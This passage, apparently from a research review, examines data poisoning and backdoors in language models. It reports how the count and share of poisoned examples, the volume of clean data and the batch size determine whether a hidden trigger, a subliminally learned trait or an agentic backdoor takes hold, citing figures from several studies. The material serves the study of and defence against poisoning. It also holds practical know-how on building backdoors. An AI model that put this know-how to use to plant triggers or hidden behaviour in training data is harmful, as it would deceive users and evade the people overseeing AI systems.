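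In their results, whether a model learned the hidden action depended on the number of poisoned examples, but whether it kept that action to the trigger depended on their balance with clean data. When the poisoned examples didn't outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with the backdoor almost never took the hidden action without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. Training loss didn't distinguish the models. In one setting, four runs ended with nearly equal losses, but the trigger worked 23% of the time in one and 99.7% in another.

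In the experiment with number lists, Clarke and colleagues found that the effect required at least about 500 poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B never answered in German after 400 poisoned lists, but it did so 18% of the time on average after 500 and 70% after 1,500. Subliminal learning may need more examples than an open demonstration because each example carries so little information about the trait. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) recovered a hidden trait almost exactly from a few hundred examples when the student could learn from the teacher's full set of token probabilities. When it was trained only on the teacher's output tokens, as in ordinary fine-tuning, tens of thousands of examples were not enough.

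In these experiments, neither the number of poisoned lists nor their share of the data was enough by itself to determine whether the poisoning worked. At the same 2.5% share, Gemma learned nothing from 750 poisoned lists in a set of 30,000, but in a single run with 2,500 in a set of 100,000 it answered Michael in German 92% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, 5,000 poisoned lists had no effect alone but a strong effect with 100,000 clean ones.

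Too much clean data can also weaken the effect. With 500 poisoned lists, the German rate in individual runs peaked at 10% to 24% when there were 25,000 or 50,000 clean lists, and at 0% to 6% when there were 100,000 or more. The rate dropped at about the point where a batch of 128 held less than one poisoned example on average. Similarly, with 100,000 clean lists, runs with batches of 64 or fewer never produced German answers, even though they had more training steps.

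The bias that Kar describes in Adam doesn't explain this, because κ would be only about 0.01 with batches of 16 and the usual β₂ of 0.999. Nor do models always need a poisoned example in every batch. GPT-3.5-turbo learned its backdoor with a batch size of 1, when fewer than one batch in a thousand contained a poisoned example. With 1,500 poisoned lists, even Qwen3-8B learned from batches averaging about half a poisoned example. Perhaps a weak signal has to recur at short intervals to be learned despite the noise from other examples, while an open demonstration produces a large enough error for the model to learn from occasional exposure.

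### Where the share matters

Without a trigger, clean examples contain the same cues as poisoned ones, so they can correct what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Under the delta rule, the association between those cues and the poisoned behavior then settles at the share of examples that are poisoned, as it did for good and bad answers to the same requests. Schrodi and colleagues (2025), whom Clarke and colleagues cite, found that subliminal learning without a trigger nearly disappeared when a quarter of the data came from a model that lacked the trait.

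In pretraining, too, poisoning has a larger effect when more of the text is poisoned. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports how often a model preferred whichever of two entities the poisoned text favoured. In the smallest model, this rate rose by 3 percentage points when 0.001% of the training text was poisoned, by 9.5 at 0.01% and by 18.6 at 0.1%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that general damage to a model's predictions on clean text also grows with the poisoned share, approximately as a power law.

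Some triggered behaviours are also harder to establish than the 250-document result suggests. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor from pretraining could survive clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and make the finished model carry out an unwanted command. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the earlier experiment, a rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts per prompt. It worked on 20% when 0.1% of the text was poisoned, which is about 200 times as much poisoned text. Each figure comes from one training run, and the corpus had a fixed size, so the number and share of poisoned documents again rose together.

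How far a learned backdoor spreads can also depend on the share of training data that is poisoned. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a coding model showed the triggered behaviour in at least 86% of cases like those in its training data at both main poisoned shares, 25% and 50%. In settings unlike the training data, the behaviour was much more frequent at 50% than at 25%, and in one set of tests it never appeared when the share was 10% or less.
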